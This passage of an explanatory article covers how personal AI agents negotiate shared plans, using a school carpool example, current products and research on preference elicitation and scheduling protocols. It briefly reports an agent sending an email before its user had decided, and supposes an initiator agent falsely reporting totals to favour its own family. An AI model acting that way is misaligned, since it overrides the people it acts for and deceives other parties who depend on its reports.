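# How Personal AI Agents Negotiate Shared Plans for Several People

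## What does it mean for several people's agents to settle a plan together?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person or household and can access private information such as a calendar or an inbox. People use such agents to book appointments, answer email and buy things. Many errands involve other people, who may have their own agents. The agents then have to find one plan that everyone accepts, such as when to meet, where to eat or how to share a car.

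Take three families who want to share the morning drive to school. One car will collect all the children at 7:30, 7:45 or 8:00, and each family has left the choice of time to its agent. The times suit the families unequally:

| | 7:30 | 7:45 | 8:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Family 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Family 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total** | **12** | **15** | **11** |

Each number is a *valuation*, which is how much an option is worth to one family. Zero means the family would do just as well driving its own child, which is what all three will do if they don't agree. The best time for the group is 7:45, where the valuations add up to 15, the highest total. If vᵢ(t) is family i's valuation of time t, the group's best time is the t that maximizes v₁(t) + v₂(t) + v₃(t).

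Adding the points makes sense only if a point means the same thing in every row, which the example assumes. Each family could instead state how much money it would pay for a given pickup time, but a rich family would pay more than a poor one for the same 15 minutes. Giving every family an equal budget of points avoids that problem but understates the preferences of families who care more than others.

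Valuations also show how strongly each family prefers one time over another, which a ranking leaves out. In a vote between 7:30 and 8:00, families 2 and 3 would choose 8:00 and win. But 7:30 has the higher total valuation because family 1 prefers it so strongly.

All three families would rather share a car at 7:45 than drive separately, so they all have a reason to agree. But each prefers a different time. Moving the pickup to 7:30 would give family 1 six more points but take nine from the other two combined, and moving it to 8:00 would give family 3 three more but take seven from the others. The agents would only have to share their preferences if every family scored the same time highest. If every time had the same total score, any gain for one family would be an equal loss for the others combined. The carpool lies between these extremes, so its agents have to look for a good plan and bargain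 over it in the same conversation.

### What an agent has, and what it may do

Nobody in the example can see the whole table. Each agent has only its own family's row, or a guess at it. The row is *private information*, which is what only the user and their agent know. (The *user* is the person or household that an agent represents; economists say "principal".) The reasons behind the numbers are private information too. For example, a parent in family 1 may have just started a job with early shifts, or a child in family 3 may sleep badly. Agents can hardly agree on a time without revealing some of this information, which means giving up some privacy. And because nobody can check another family's row, a family may be tempted to misstate its own.

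The agent's authority comes entirely from its user. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) rely on an old view of delegation, citing Hobbes and Locke, in which a delegate exercises a right its user already holds and gains no right of its own. They are writing about websites that shut out users' agents, but the idea also applies to neighbours. Family 1's agent may accept 7:45 because family 1 may accept it. It cannot accept for family 2, however good the total looks, so the agents can settle on the best plan only if everyone agrees to it.

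Whether the agent uses that authority as the family would wish is a separate question, which Pattison and colleagues list among the unsolved problems. Even in everyday tasks, an agent can have access without having permission. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, describes drafting an email to a company's press representative through Instinct, a personal agent that works through ordinary messaging apps. The agent sent the email while he was still deciding what to say. No harm came of it, and he has since told the agent always to ask first. If an agent agreed to a 7:30 pickup before the family had decided, the mistake would be more serious, because two other families would already have planned their mornings around it.

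A family can guard against this by giving the final approval itself, though it will be interrupted more often. Or it can give its agent limited authority, such as permission to accept anything from 7:45 onwards but ask about anything earlier.

### Talking directly, sharing an assistant, or following a rule

The three agents could negotiate with each other, the families could share one assistant, or they could send their valuations to a fixed rule that works out the plan. All three methods can lead to 7:45, but they differ in whom or what a family has to trust.

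In a direct negotiation, family 1's agent might propose 7:30, family 2's agent might reject that and offer 7:45, and so on until all three accept or give up. Each agent deals with *counterparties*, meaning the other agents or the people behind them. No outsider needs to see the whole table. But each family depends heavily on its own agent's skill, since nobody else in the conversation is looking after that family. A commenter on an essay by Ben Hylak asked what happens when one side's agent runs on a more advanced model.

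The family also relies on its agent's discretion, and *Agent to Agent communication is coming* (Hylak, 2026) explains why that is hard to enforce. When an assistant serves one user, ordinary software around the model (the "harness") can restrict every database search to that user's records, and no message to the model can get around the restriction. This protects much less when agents talk to each other, because family 2's agent is questioning an agent that is allowed to read everything family 1 has. Hylak would be happy for his roommate's agent to find out whether he has recently bought dish soap, but would not want it to ask for the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought. Both questions need the same access to his order history. He concludes that protection will have to move from the harness into the model, and that agents will have to learn something like social tact.

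That goes a little too far, because software can still give the negotiating agent only part of the record, such as the free and busy hours in a calendar, and an agent cannot leak what it never received. But the agent then negotiates less well, because it cannot tell from free and busy hours alone that family 1 could manage 7:45 if necessary.

A shared assistant removes the need to bargain. All three families tell it what they want, and it finds 7:45 by adding up their preferences. But the families now need it to be impartial, which nobody expects of a personal agent, and to use family 3's reasons without revealing them to family 1. They must also trust the company that runs it with all three families' information. If the assistant is biased towards whoever set it up, the other families have no agent of their own to detect it.

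The remaining possibility is a *mechanism*, a fixed rule that turns everyone's reports into a plan and, sometimes, payments. For example, the rule could be to have each family give each possible time a number, then choose the time with the largest total. A show of hands is also a mechanism. Applying the rule takes no tact or judgement, and if the rule and the reports are open, anyone can redo the calculation. If the reports are secret, the families must trust whoever runs the rule to apply it as announced and to keep the reports safe. They may also have to trust each other to report honestly, since a family can sway a simple sum by exaggerating its numbers.

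Personal agents can fill in the reports that a mechanism uses. Sze and Zhang's *Engineering an Agentic Scheduler*, a November 2026 post on a Microsoft developer blog, describes a scheduler with a similar division of labour. A language model reasons about where sessions should go, while the scheduling process itself stays deterministic (the same inputs always give the same result) and open to inspection. The post's example is a sports team that needs four hours of training in two-hour sessions, which is simpler than three households with rival wishes. Still, the split would suit the carpool, because language models are good at turning "mornings are chaos, but we could probably do quarter to" into something like a number, and a plain rule can then choose the plan.

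### Products on the market in late 2026

Google's Gemini, one of the most widely available agents, acts for one user at a time. Google launched Gemini's task mode in May 2026 as Gemini Spark, a feature for paying subscribers, and renamed it in October (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). On 17 November, Google made it free in six countries, with some new features starting in the United States (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*).

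According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini can draw on the user's email, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards. Woodward describes asking it to book an early Friday service for the family car. It rang the two nearest dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked a time and put it in his calendar in under five minutes. Users can set a hard limit on spending, and Google built the agent to stop and ask before steps such as clicking "Buy". Woodward concedes that testing has not removed every mistake.

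The other party in that example was a business that wanted the booking, so there was little to bargain over. Gemini said at the start of the call that it was an AI. European Union rules have required systems that ring businesses to disclose this since 2 August 2026, as Constantin reports in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (2026). Google also runs each account's tasks on a virtual machine that no other user shares. That is a sensible way to protect one person's errands, but three families' agents would need some channel between their machines to discuss a carpool.

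Google has a different product for groups called Tabletop, which Nurik introduced in *Try Tabletop* (2026) on 11 November. This Google Labs experiment puts one agent into a space the whole group shares. People add links, files and ideas, then ask the agent for a trip itinerary, a dinner poll, an expense splitter or a tournament bracket (Newsroom America, *Google Labs Launches Tabletop, a Real-Time Collaborative Space for Group Planning*, 2026). Others join through an invitation link, and everyone can work in the space at the same time, as in an online document. Members can also vote on ideas and react to suggestions (Sood, *Google's new Tabletop experiment wants to fix the worst part*, 2026). Adults in the United States could join a waiting list for access.

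Tabletop, a shared assistant, can also set up a poll, which is a simple mechanism. How well a poll works depends on the question. If the three carpool families voted for their favourite times, each time would get one vote. The families would learn that they disagreed, but not that all of them could accept 7:45.

Several companies sell assistants to families. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти переходять у месенджери та беруть на себе повсякденні завдання* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a survey by the technology site TechCrunch, names Fambot, Ohai, Ollie and Orbits. Fambot gathers information from school messages, sports activities, calendars and meal plans, and every evening sends a summary of the next day. Ollie, which launched in June 2026, keeps track of calendars, email and reminders. Orbits can shop, book venues, change appointments and order household services. In the carpool, a product like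 these would act for one household, which is one row of the table. Within that household it is already a small shared assistant, since parents and children may want different things from the same evening.

Agents of different households deal with each other directly on at least one product, Instinct. The company raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation in September 2026, when its service was still invitation-only. The fullest account comes from its founder, Noah Shinn, in an interview published in Chinese translation in 虎嗅's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026). Shinn says that when two Instinct users want to meet, their agents can find a time that suits both and add it to their calendars, without the usual rounds of email. He also describes a group of about six friends whose agents plan a weekly outing together. The agents compare the friends' free time and interests, including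 what they have recently played on Spotify, and pick a concert or other event. Once, they also ordered a large Uber, worked out the pickup order and alerted each friend a few minutes before the car arrived.

Shinn addresses the problem of discretion with what he calls a trust network, in which users connect only with people they trust and set permissions for each relationship. A couple might share nearly everything, while a colleague's agent might see only free slots and the emails about a joint project. If the colleague's agent tried to access more, the user's own agent would block the attempt and raise an alarm.

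This is a company describing its own product in the week of a funding announcement. Users' posts that Hylak reproduces offer some independent evidence. One man wrote that he had asked his Instinct to get a Netflix code from his sister's agent, and a woman had hers contact her boyfriend's agent to plan a surprise. The posts suggest that people do send requests from one agent to another, but they don't show how good the resulting plans are. Shinn's examples are mostly searches for something everybody will like, which is closer to comparing notes than to the carpool, where somebody has to give way.

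Instinct's personal agent can also act as a shared one. 商傳媒's *Instinct推AI聊天幫手 群組協作免帳號提升便利* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that the agent can now join group chats and help to organise trips, dinners and shared rides, even when some members have no account. A parent without an account would then be planning a carpool through another family's agent. The company says its agents do not share a user's information, or act for that user, without explicit permission. This protects the family that owns the agent, but it does not make the agent impartial towards the other parent.

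When both sides use Instinct, one company runs both agents. The families are therefore trusting a common operator, much as they would with a shared assistant, even though the agents may appear to negotiate directly. In the interview at 虎嗅, Shinn rejects advertising because it would give the agent a motive to manipulate its user, and says the company plans to earn commissions from merchants instead. Commissions are probably better for users than advertising, but they still give the company a commercial interest in the plan, because it could earn money if six friends hire a car but not if three families use their own cars.

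Agents from different companies need common rules for dealing with each other. The Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard, sets such rules for dealings between a person's agent and a business. It lets the business grant access in steps, rather than either blocking agents or letting them do anything. At a hotel, for instance, any agent may search for rooms, an agent may see reservations once its user has signed in, and it may book a room with the user's approval. A carpool could use similar steps. Any neighbour's agent might ask which mornings a family needs a lift, only the agents of families in the carpool could learn which times are impossible, and no agent would accept a pickup time until its own family had approved it.

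## How does an agent find out what its user wants?

In the carpool example, each agent needed only three numbers from its family, one for each pickup time. Most shared plans have more parts. Suppose the families must also settle ten yes-or-no points, such as whether the car brings the children home, whether it waits for a child who is late, and whether it runs on Fridays. Each point doubles the number of possible plans, so m points give 2ᵐ plans. Ten points give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, which is more than any parent will score.

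An agent would need only one value for each point in a plan if those values simply added up, but often they don't. For a four-year-old, a place in the car and a booster seat are each useless without the other. The agent therefore has to ask a few well-chosen questions and work out the rest. This is called *preference elicitation*, which means finding out how much a person values different options by asking questions or observing choices.

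Most of the theory comes from combinatorial auctions, where people bid for sets of items, or "bundles". A full valuation gives a value for every possible bundle, so with 30 items it has more than a billion entries, as Nisan and Segal (2006) point out in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*.

### How much people have to communicate

Nisan and Segal showed that when two people divide L items, any procedure that always finds the efficient division, meaning the one with the highest total valuation, needs at least 2ᴸ − 1 numbers in the worst case. That is as many as one person's full valuation, which has a number for every bundle except the empty one, which is worth zero. This is true even if both people answer every question honestly.

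Accepting a slightly worse division does little to reduce the communication needed. When two people are dividing items, giving everything to whoever values the full set more guarantees at least half of the best possible total value. Any procedure that guarantees more than half needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

The hardest cases are those in which every division has the same total value because one person's gain always equals the other's loss. Families sharing a car rarely have such opposed interests, and their agents usually know something about them in advance, which can greatly reduce how much the agents need to communicate. Nisan and Segal show that if each person's values for single items add up, L numbers are enough, where L is the number of items. But if the agents know only that each extra item is worth less than the one before, finding the efficient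 division can still take exponentially many numbers.

Asking in rounds also helps, because an agent can then skip questions about plans that other people's answers have ruled out. In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) found that, in two kinds of auction, getting close to the efficient result took exponentially more communication with a single round of reports than with a modest amount of back-and-forth.

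### Three questions about the pickup time

Nisan and Segal also showed that any procedure that finds the efficient option in a list, such as a list of pickup times, must also uncover *supporting prices*. These are charges and bonuses under which each person, thinking only of themselves, would pick that option. Agents can ask their users about these prices.

Suppose the three agents suspect that 7:45 is best. They attach a charge or a bonus, in points, to each of the other two times. The amounts differ between families, but for each time they cancel out across the three. The families' valuations then become:

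| | 7:30 | 7:45 | 8:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Family 2 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Family 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | 8 − 4 = 4 |

Each agent asks its family one question. Family 1's agent asks, "Would you rather have 7:45, or 7:30 and lose seven points, or 8:00 and gain two?" Family 1 chooses 7:45, which gives it 4 points instead of 3 or 2. The other two families also choose 7:45 from their own offers, so the agents settle on that time.

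To see why, let pᵢ(t) be family i's charge for time t, with a bonus counted as a negative charge. The three answers mean that vᵢ(7:45) ≥ vᵢ(t) − pᵢ(t) for every family and every time. When the agents add the three inequalities for any given time, the charges cancel, so the total value of 7:45 is at least as high as that of any other time. Nobody has stated any of the nine numbers, and no points change hands. In a separate chapter, Segal describes the general form of this check, which offers each person a set of alternatives and asks whether the proposal is the best of them.

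Whoever set the charges in this example could see the whole table. Real agents would have to guess the charges and then correct them. Suppose they first charge family 1 only four points for 7:30 and give the other two families a bonus of two points each. Family 1 picks 7:30, which is worth 6 to it after the charge, while the others stay with 7:45. The agents then raise family 1's charge to seven and add the extra three points to family 2's bonus, which produces the table above. Only families 1 and 2 need a second question, so the process takes five answers in total.

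A few answers can be enough because the agents are looking for one good plan. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) describe the goal as more to produce the best outcome than to learn each person's valuation.

Few parents think in points, so an agent might instead ask whether a parent would still want 7:30 if it meant driving on two extra mornings a month. This question is easier to answer, but the agent then has to guess how many points two mornings are worth. The method also depends on parents answering honestly.

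### Learning a valuation from answers

The questions in the example are *demand queries*, which ask what someone would choose at given prices. A *value query* asks for a number, such as how much 7:30 is worth. Each answer to a demand query compares the chosen option with all the others. *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005) proved that a manageable number of demand queries can replace several other types of question. Unlike weaker types of question, they can also get as close to the efficient allocation as is generally possible with a manageable amount of communication.

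A proxy is a program that asks a person such questions and then bids on their behalf, which is much the same job as a personal agent's. *Applying learning algorithms to preference elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) showed how to build one from standard methods for learning an unknown function. Their proxy starts with an empty list of bundles and their values, and adds to it whenever the person turns down what the auction offers.

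Suppose the proxy asks family 3 what it would choose at the current prices, and the family picks a morning lift, a booster seat and a lift home, worth 8 points together. The proxy then leaves out one item at a time:

1. Without the lift home, the bundle is still worth 8, so the proxy drops the lift home.
2. Without the booster seat, it is worth nothing, so the seat stays.
3. Without the morning lift, it is also worth nothing, so the lift stays.

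The proxy records a value of 8 for "morning lift with booster seat". To value any other bundle, the proxy finds the listed bundles contained in it and uses the highest of their values. The process ends when the family is content with what it gets at the current prices.

The method relies on the assumption that an extra item never makes a bundle worse, because the owner could throw it away. This holds for goods such as jam but not for duties such as driving on Tuesdays, so a carpool agent would have to treat duties separately. The method is also tiring for users, because each entry on the list takes one demand query and up to one value query per item. A family with three entries and six items could face 21 questions.

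### Using a language model to fill the gaps

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to estimate the values a person hasn't stated. In each round of its auction, each person's proxy submits a list of bundles and values, and the auctioneer calculates the allocation with the highest total value and a price for every bundle. If someone is unhappy with their bundle at that price, their proxy updates its list and the auctioneer recalculates.

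The proxy has three main versions. In the first, the model chooses what to ask next but records only the values the person gives. In the second, it also estimates what the person would pay for every other bundle, one at a time, using the conversation so far and a description of the auction. Because an overestimate could make someone pay more than a bundle is worth to them, the proxy multiplies each estimate by 0.75, so an estimate of $600 becomes a bid of $450.

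The third version begins with a question in ordinary language, such as which electronics the person wants and how much they would spend. The answer goes into the transcript and influences every later estimate. This turns one sentence of free text into a formal valuation, with a number for each of the 64 possible bundles of six items.

The traditional proxy of Lahaie and Parkes needed about ten interactions with each person to reach 75% of the best possible total. The first version also needed about ten, the second needed four, and the third needed two, which is the reported fivefold saving. Letting the model choose the questions saved nothing by itself, so most of the gain must come from the estimates and the opening question.

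A score of 75% can still mean a wrong choice. In the carpool, 7:30 is not the best option, yet it gives 12 of the 15 available points, or 80%. The traditional questions remain slightly better for finding the exact valuation. A hybrid that started with the language model and later switched to the traditional questions got close to the right values sooner, but took about ten more interactions to get them exactly right.

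All 27 bidders were simulated. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a description of each bidder's tastes, used that description to value all 64 bundles, and answered the proxy's questions. The researchers stored those values so they could calculate the best allocation and score the result. One bidder, Cecilia, is a digital artist who would pay $120 for a stylus and $720 for the stylus with a tablet. Her description also gives rules for other bundles, including a 20% discount when two items do the same job.

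Few real people could describe their tastes so precisely. GPT-4o mini also ran the proxies, which may have made it easier for the proxies to interpret the bidders' answers. When Huang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash value bundles from the same descriptions, it gave broadly similar numbers. That is reassuring about the simulation, but we still don't know how well either model would interpret a tired parent's text message. They leave tests with people to future work.

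### Letting a model answer for the user

In a second 2025 study, *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues had a language model answer most of the questions itself. They worked on university course allocation, where students compete for places and care about how courses fit together. Some business schools already use a system called Course Match, in which students fill in a form with a value for each course and adjustments for particular pairs. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students made little use of the adjustments and made mistakes.

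In the new method, a student fills in the form and also writes a single statement in ordinary language. She might say that she wants her classes close together, prefers morning labs and would like to take two related courses at once. The system uses the form to make a first estimate of her valuation. A language model then reads her statement and answers about 300 questions on her behalf, each a choice between two schedules.

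The system uses these answers to correct its first estimate. It assumes that the student would choose A over B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B))), where v is her valuation. A one-point advantage gives A a 73% chance, and a three-point advantage gives it 95%. The system adjusts its estimate of v until her answers are likely under this formula, using a training method that tolerates some wrong answers.

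The statement raised the value of the student's schedule by an average of 19.3% compared with the form alone. An older method, in which students answered 20 comparison questions themselves, raised it by 14.2%. But the new method gave the student a worse schedule in 26 of 100 runs.

These students were synthetic too. A simulator produced their preferences and their mistakes on the form, with error rates based on the laboratory experiment, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B wrote their statements. The researchers gave every course unlimited places, so the test measured how well the system learned each student's preferences without competition for seats. The gain depended partly on students making mistakes on the form. It shrank to about 4% when the simulator's error settings were halved, small enough that it could be due to chance.

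The language model answered about 72% of the comparisons correctly. To find out how much accuracy matters, Soumalias and colleagues replaced it with a simulated proxy that made random errors at a chosen rate:

| Correct answers | Change in the value of the schedule |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

A proxy that was right slightly more often than not therefore left students worse off than the form did. The researchers also proved that, with any accuracy above 50%, the student's true valuation is among those that best fit the training data, but a system trained on a limited number of noisy answers may still fail to find it.

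A language model's misunderstandings may do more damage than random errors. If a model misreads "I can't do Fridays" as a mild preference, it will get every comparison involving a Friday wrong in the same direction. The language model gained less at 72% accuracy than the simulated proxy did at 70%, which fits this explanation, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Newer models should make fewer mistakes. In a short trial, OpenAI's o1 got over 80% of the comparisons right before the researchers ended the trial because of its cost.

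### Tests with real people

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, July 2026) reports two experiments, in which one group of 450 people judged moral dilemmas and another of 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices between two options, and the system tried to predict that person's other choices.

Two films differ in hundreds of ways, so it is hard to tell from one choice which difference mattered. The researchers had a language model, Qwen3-32B, list reasons someone might choose either option, then condense them into ten themes, such as emotional depth and amount of action. Learning people's preferences on these themes gave more accurate predictions than using ten arbitrary dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

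Some participants could also correct the system. After each choice, it showed three plain-language guesses about the person, such as that they love highly emotional films. One group could confirm or remove each guess, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale. Confirming or removing guesses improved accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no reliable difference for films. Changing their strength improved accuracy by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

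People who had confirmed or removed guesses about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one made without their corrections, even though it predicted their choices no better. So when a family says that its agent's description sounds right, that is weak evidence that the agent has understood them. The agent would learn more by predicting the family's answer to a new question and then asking the question. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, as is true of any new agent.

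### Predicting preferences from a profile

An agent could try to avoid asking questions by working from what it already knows about a household, such as its members' ages, jobs and cars. *PEMAND* (Sun, Sameen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on records from three American surveys. For each household, Llama 3.1 8B turned the survey data into a first-person profile of each member. The simulated members made separate proposals, then discussed them until they agreed. During the discussion, a language model acting as moderator rejected remarks that didn't fit a profile or broke a household constraint.

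The system predicted how many trips a household made, or whether the household moved. In a survey of the Puget Sound region around Seattle, its trip predictions were off by 1.99 trips on average, compared with 2.75 for the best conventional method. They were within two trips of the actual number for 78% of households in that survey and 60% in a national one.

Little of this success came from the profiles. When the researchers only combined the simulated members' first proposals, the average error was 3.70 trips, worse than every conventional method in the comparison. Most of the improvement came from further training and the moderator. Part of that training used the real outcomes of other households, so the system learned what different kinds of households tend to do.

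The study's main results are also about household totals. Two parents can divide six trips between them in many ways, so a correct total doesn't show that the system got either parent's wishes right. Sun and colleagues also checked some individual attitudes, such as sensitivity to prices and satisfaction with life. The simulated answers came within one step of the real person's answer 74% of the time in the national travel survey and 90% in the survey on moving home. That is a loose standard, since the middle of a five-step scale is within one step of every answer except the two extremes.

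A profile can suggest that a parent with an early shift would prefer 7:30, but the agent has to ask whether 7:45 would be a minor inconvenience or a serious problem. Asking takes time. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment in which people traded chips with optional AI help, waiting for the AI's advice left players less time to review it and draft their own offers. Asking at the start may be a reasonable compromise. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated negotiations with eight models, in which consulting the user only at the start produced about half the gain of having the user available throughout.

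## How did scheduling agents agree before language models?

Once each agent has its family's numbers, the agents still have to agree on a time. Computer scientists have worked on this step since the 1980s, usually with meetings as their example (Renting, 2025, *Learning in automated negotiation*). Their agents exchanged numbers and fixed codes instead of sentences, so one can work out exactly what each message achieves and what it reveals.

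### The carpool as a constraint problem

The standard description of such a task is a *distributed constraint optimization problem*, or DCOP. It consists of:

- a set of agents;
- a set of variables, each owned by one agent, which alone can set it;
- a domain for each variable, which is the list of values it can take;
- a set of score functions, each of which depends on one or more variables.

The agents try to choose values that make the sum of all the scores as high as possible.

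In the carpool, the agent of family i owns one variable, xᵢ, which is the time it writes in that family's calendar. The domain is 7:30, 7:45, 8:00 or "no carpool". Each family has a private score vᵢ(xᵢ), which is its row of the table, with "no carpool" worth zero. Each pair of families also has a shared score s(xᵢ, xⱼ), which is 0 if their two entries match and −∞ if they differ. The agents therefore maximize

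v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + s(x₁, x₂) + s(x₁, x₃) + s(x₂, x₃).

If all three write 7:45, the sum is 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. If family 1's agent writes 7:30 while the others write 7:45, the private scores add up to 21, but the mismatch makes the total −∞.

Giving every family its own copy of the pickup time keeps each family's valuations inside its private score, so no agent has to reveal anything before the negotiation starts. It also fits the limits of each agent's authority, since no agent can write in another family's calendar. *Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms* (Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) used the same layout for meetings.

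In *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem* (Modi and Veloso, 2005), the shared scores only require agreement, as in the carpool. They call this a multiagent agreement problem, or MAP, and add two conditions that most households would recognize. New plans arrive one at a time and have to fit around existing ones, and an agent isn't allowed to discuss a plan with anyone who isn't part of it.

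### Sending every number to one agent

The simplest way to solve the problem is to collect all the numbers in one place. A protocol called IMAP (incremental MAP) does this. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CalBench*, a test of language-model scheduling assistants that uses several older kinds of protocol for comparison. In the carpool, it would work like this:

1. Family 1's agent, acting as initiator, asks the other two agents for their numbers.
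2. Family 2's agent sends 0, 6 and 3, and family 3's agent sends 2, 5 and 8.
3. Family 1's agent adds its own numbers and gets totals of 12, 15 and 11.
4. It announces 7:45, and every agent writes that time in its family's calendar.

In CalBench, the agents send costs instead of valuations. A free slot has a cost of zero, a slot with a movable errand has the cost of moving that errand, and some slots are impossible. The initiator picks the slot with the lowest total cost. IMAP finds the best available slot for the new meeting, but it treats earlier meetings with other people as fixed, even if moving one would help everyone.

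Family 1's agent now knows the other two families' valuations, but they know almost nothing about family 1's and can't check the agent's addition. It could falsely claim that 7:30 had the highest total and gain six points for its own family. IMAP therefore suits colleagues who trust the initiator better than neighbours with competing interests.

An agent can reveal less by leaving out the strength of its preferences. In *Opportunities for Learning in Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling*, Crawford and Veloso built an "open negotiator" that sent all its free slots to the other agents, much as people do when they share a calendar.

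### Asking for a yes or no

Agents can reveal still less by answering questions about one slot at a time. In SD-MAP, which Zou and colleagues adapted from a 2004 paper by Modi and Veloso, the initiator proposes a slot and each of the other agents replies whether it is possible. If everyone accepts, the initiator confirms the slot. Otherwise it proposes the next one.

Suppose each family accepts any time it values above zero. Family 1's agent proposes 7:30, which family 3 accepts and family 2 rejects. The agent then proposes 7:45, and both accept. The agents have found the best time without exchanging valuations.

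They were lucky that the zeros in the table ruled out both of the other times. If family 2 valued 7:30 at 1 instead of 0, it would accept the first proposal and the negotiation would end there. Family 1 would get 10 points, family 2 would get 1 and family 3 would get 2, for a total of 13 instead of 15. Yes-or-no answers don't show whether a family likes a time or can barely manage it.

The result would also depend on who went first. If family 3's agent started with its favourite, 8:00, family 1 would reject it. Family 3's agent would then propose 7:45, and everyone would accept.

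The "SD" in SD-MAP stands for scheduling difficulty, which determines what happens when a proposed slot is already taken. Suppose a parent in family 2 walks the dog with a neighbour at 7:45. The agent must either move the walk or reject the carpool. Under Modi and Veloso's rule, it moves the existing plan if that plan would be easier to reschedule than the new one.

The agents estimate how hard an event is to reschedule from how full people's calendars are. If everyone has half their mornings free, a random morning slot suits both dog walkers with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but suits all three carpool families with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The walk is easier to reschedule, so the agents move the walk. This calculation treats the calendars as independent, which is only roughly true of people who often meet each other.

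Modi and Veloso tested four rules on a simulated organization of 32 people, whose calendars ranged from 30% full at the bottom of the hierarchy to 90% full at the top. In each of 500 runs, the agents had to schedule a new four-person meeting and reschedule any meetings it displaced.

| When a new meeting clashes with an old one | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Always move the old meeting | 77% |
| Never move it | about half |
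| Move it if it has fewer participants | 28% |
| Move it if it is easier to reschedule | 2% |

When agents always moved the existing meeting, they set off chains of further moves, and the runs failed because they ran out of time. The scheduling-difficulty rule avoided most of this, but it required each agent to know how full the other people's calendars were, which is also private. In their tests, Zou and colleagues used the simpler rule of counting participants, and SD-MAP scheduled fewer than two-thirds of the meetings. A version that accounted for how full the calendars were might have done better.

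### Offering several slots and paying for inconvenience

*A Faithful Mechanism for Incremental Multi-Agent Agreement Problems* (Farhadi and Jennings, 2021) describes a protocol that falls between these two approaches, the distributed score-based multi-round mechanism (DSM). The initiator offers a few slots at once, and the others score them. An artificial currency called convenience points gives the initiator an incentive to take the scores into account.

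Suppose again that family 2 values 7:30 at 1, and that the agents use three scores: 0 for impossible, 1 for possible but unsatisfactory, and 2 for completely satisfactory. A round could then go as follows:

1. Family 1's agent offers 7:30 and 7:45.
2. The other two agents each give 7:30 a score of 1 and 7:45 a score of 2.
3. A score of 0 or 2 is free, but a score of 1 costs one convenience point. Family 1 therefore collects two points, one from each of the others. (If the round had ended without a deal, they would have got their points back.)
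4. Family 1's agent chooses a time. If it chooses 7:45, it owes nothing, because both of the others are completely satisfied. If it chooses 7:30, it has to compensate them.

The compensation is set so that the other two families can expect to break even. Each always pays family 1 one point, so if they think family 1 is equally likely to choose either time, each must receive two points when it chooses 7:30. Family 1 collects two points in either case and pays out four if it chooses 7:30, so it ends up two points down with 7:30 and two points up with 7:45.

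Those four convenience points may or may not outweigh the six extra points of value that family 1 gets from 7:30. Convenience points are useful only in later negotiations, so family 1 has a reason to save them if it expects to make many more plans with its neighbours, but not if it is about to move away.

Farhadi and Jennings call a mechanism *faithful* if every agent does best for itself by following all the rules. The rules require honest answers. Because no central authority runs the negotiation, they also require agents to do the calculations correctly, make an allowed number of offers and pay the compensation they owe. A faithful initiator may still choose 7:30 if it is willing to pay for it.

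The proof assumes that failing to agree is infinitely bad for everyone. That may be nearly true for a meeting that has to take place, but carpool families who fail to agree can each drive their own child. The protocol also needs a system to give out and track the points.

The initiator must also decide how many slots to offer. Each offer reduces the initiator's privacy by revealing a slot it could manage. If each slot has a probability p of suiting all the others, the chance that at least one of L offers succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. With p = 0.5, that chance is 50% for one offer, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. The third offer reveals as much as the second but adds only half as much to the chance of success. In the version that Zou and colleagues built, the initiator weighs this gain against the loss of privacy and the trouble of another round.

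An initiator that highly values privacy offers its favourite slots one by one, and the group takes the first that everyone can manage, so the initiator can get its way just by revealing little. In the carpool, that slot would again be 7:30. Farhadi and Jennings found in simulations that the more the initiator valued its privacy, the better the plan was for the initiator and the worse it was for everyone else.

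The rules can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of offers per round. In simulated negotiations among 5 to 10 agents with 100 options, raising the minimum from 1 to 25 produced better plans but increased the peak privacy loss by 57%. After subtracting penalties for lost privacy and extra rounds, DSM achieved at most 73% to 79% of what a fully trusted central planner could, depending on how heavily the agents weighted privacy and speed.

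### Measuring the loss of privacy

To compare protocols, researchers need a number for how much privacy each one costs. Many use *valuations of possible states* (VPS), which Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*. It measures privacy by what other people believe about someone, and how that person values those beliefs. The framework allows many formulas. Zou and colleagues use a simple one:

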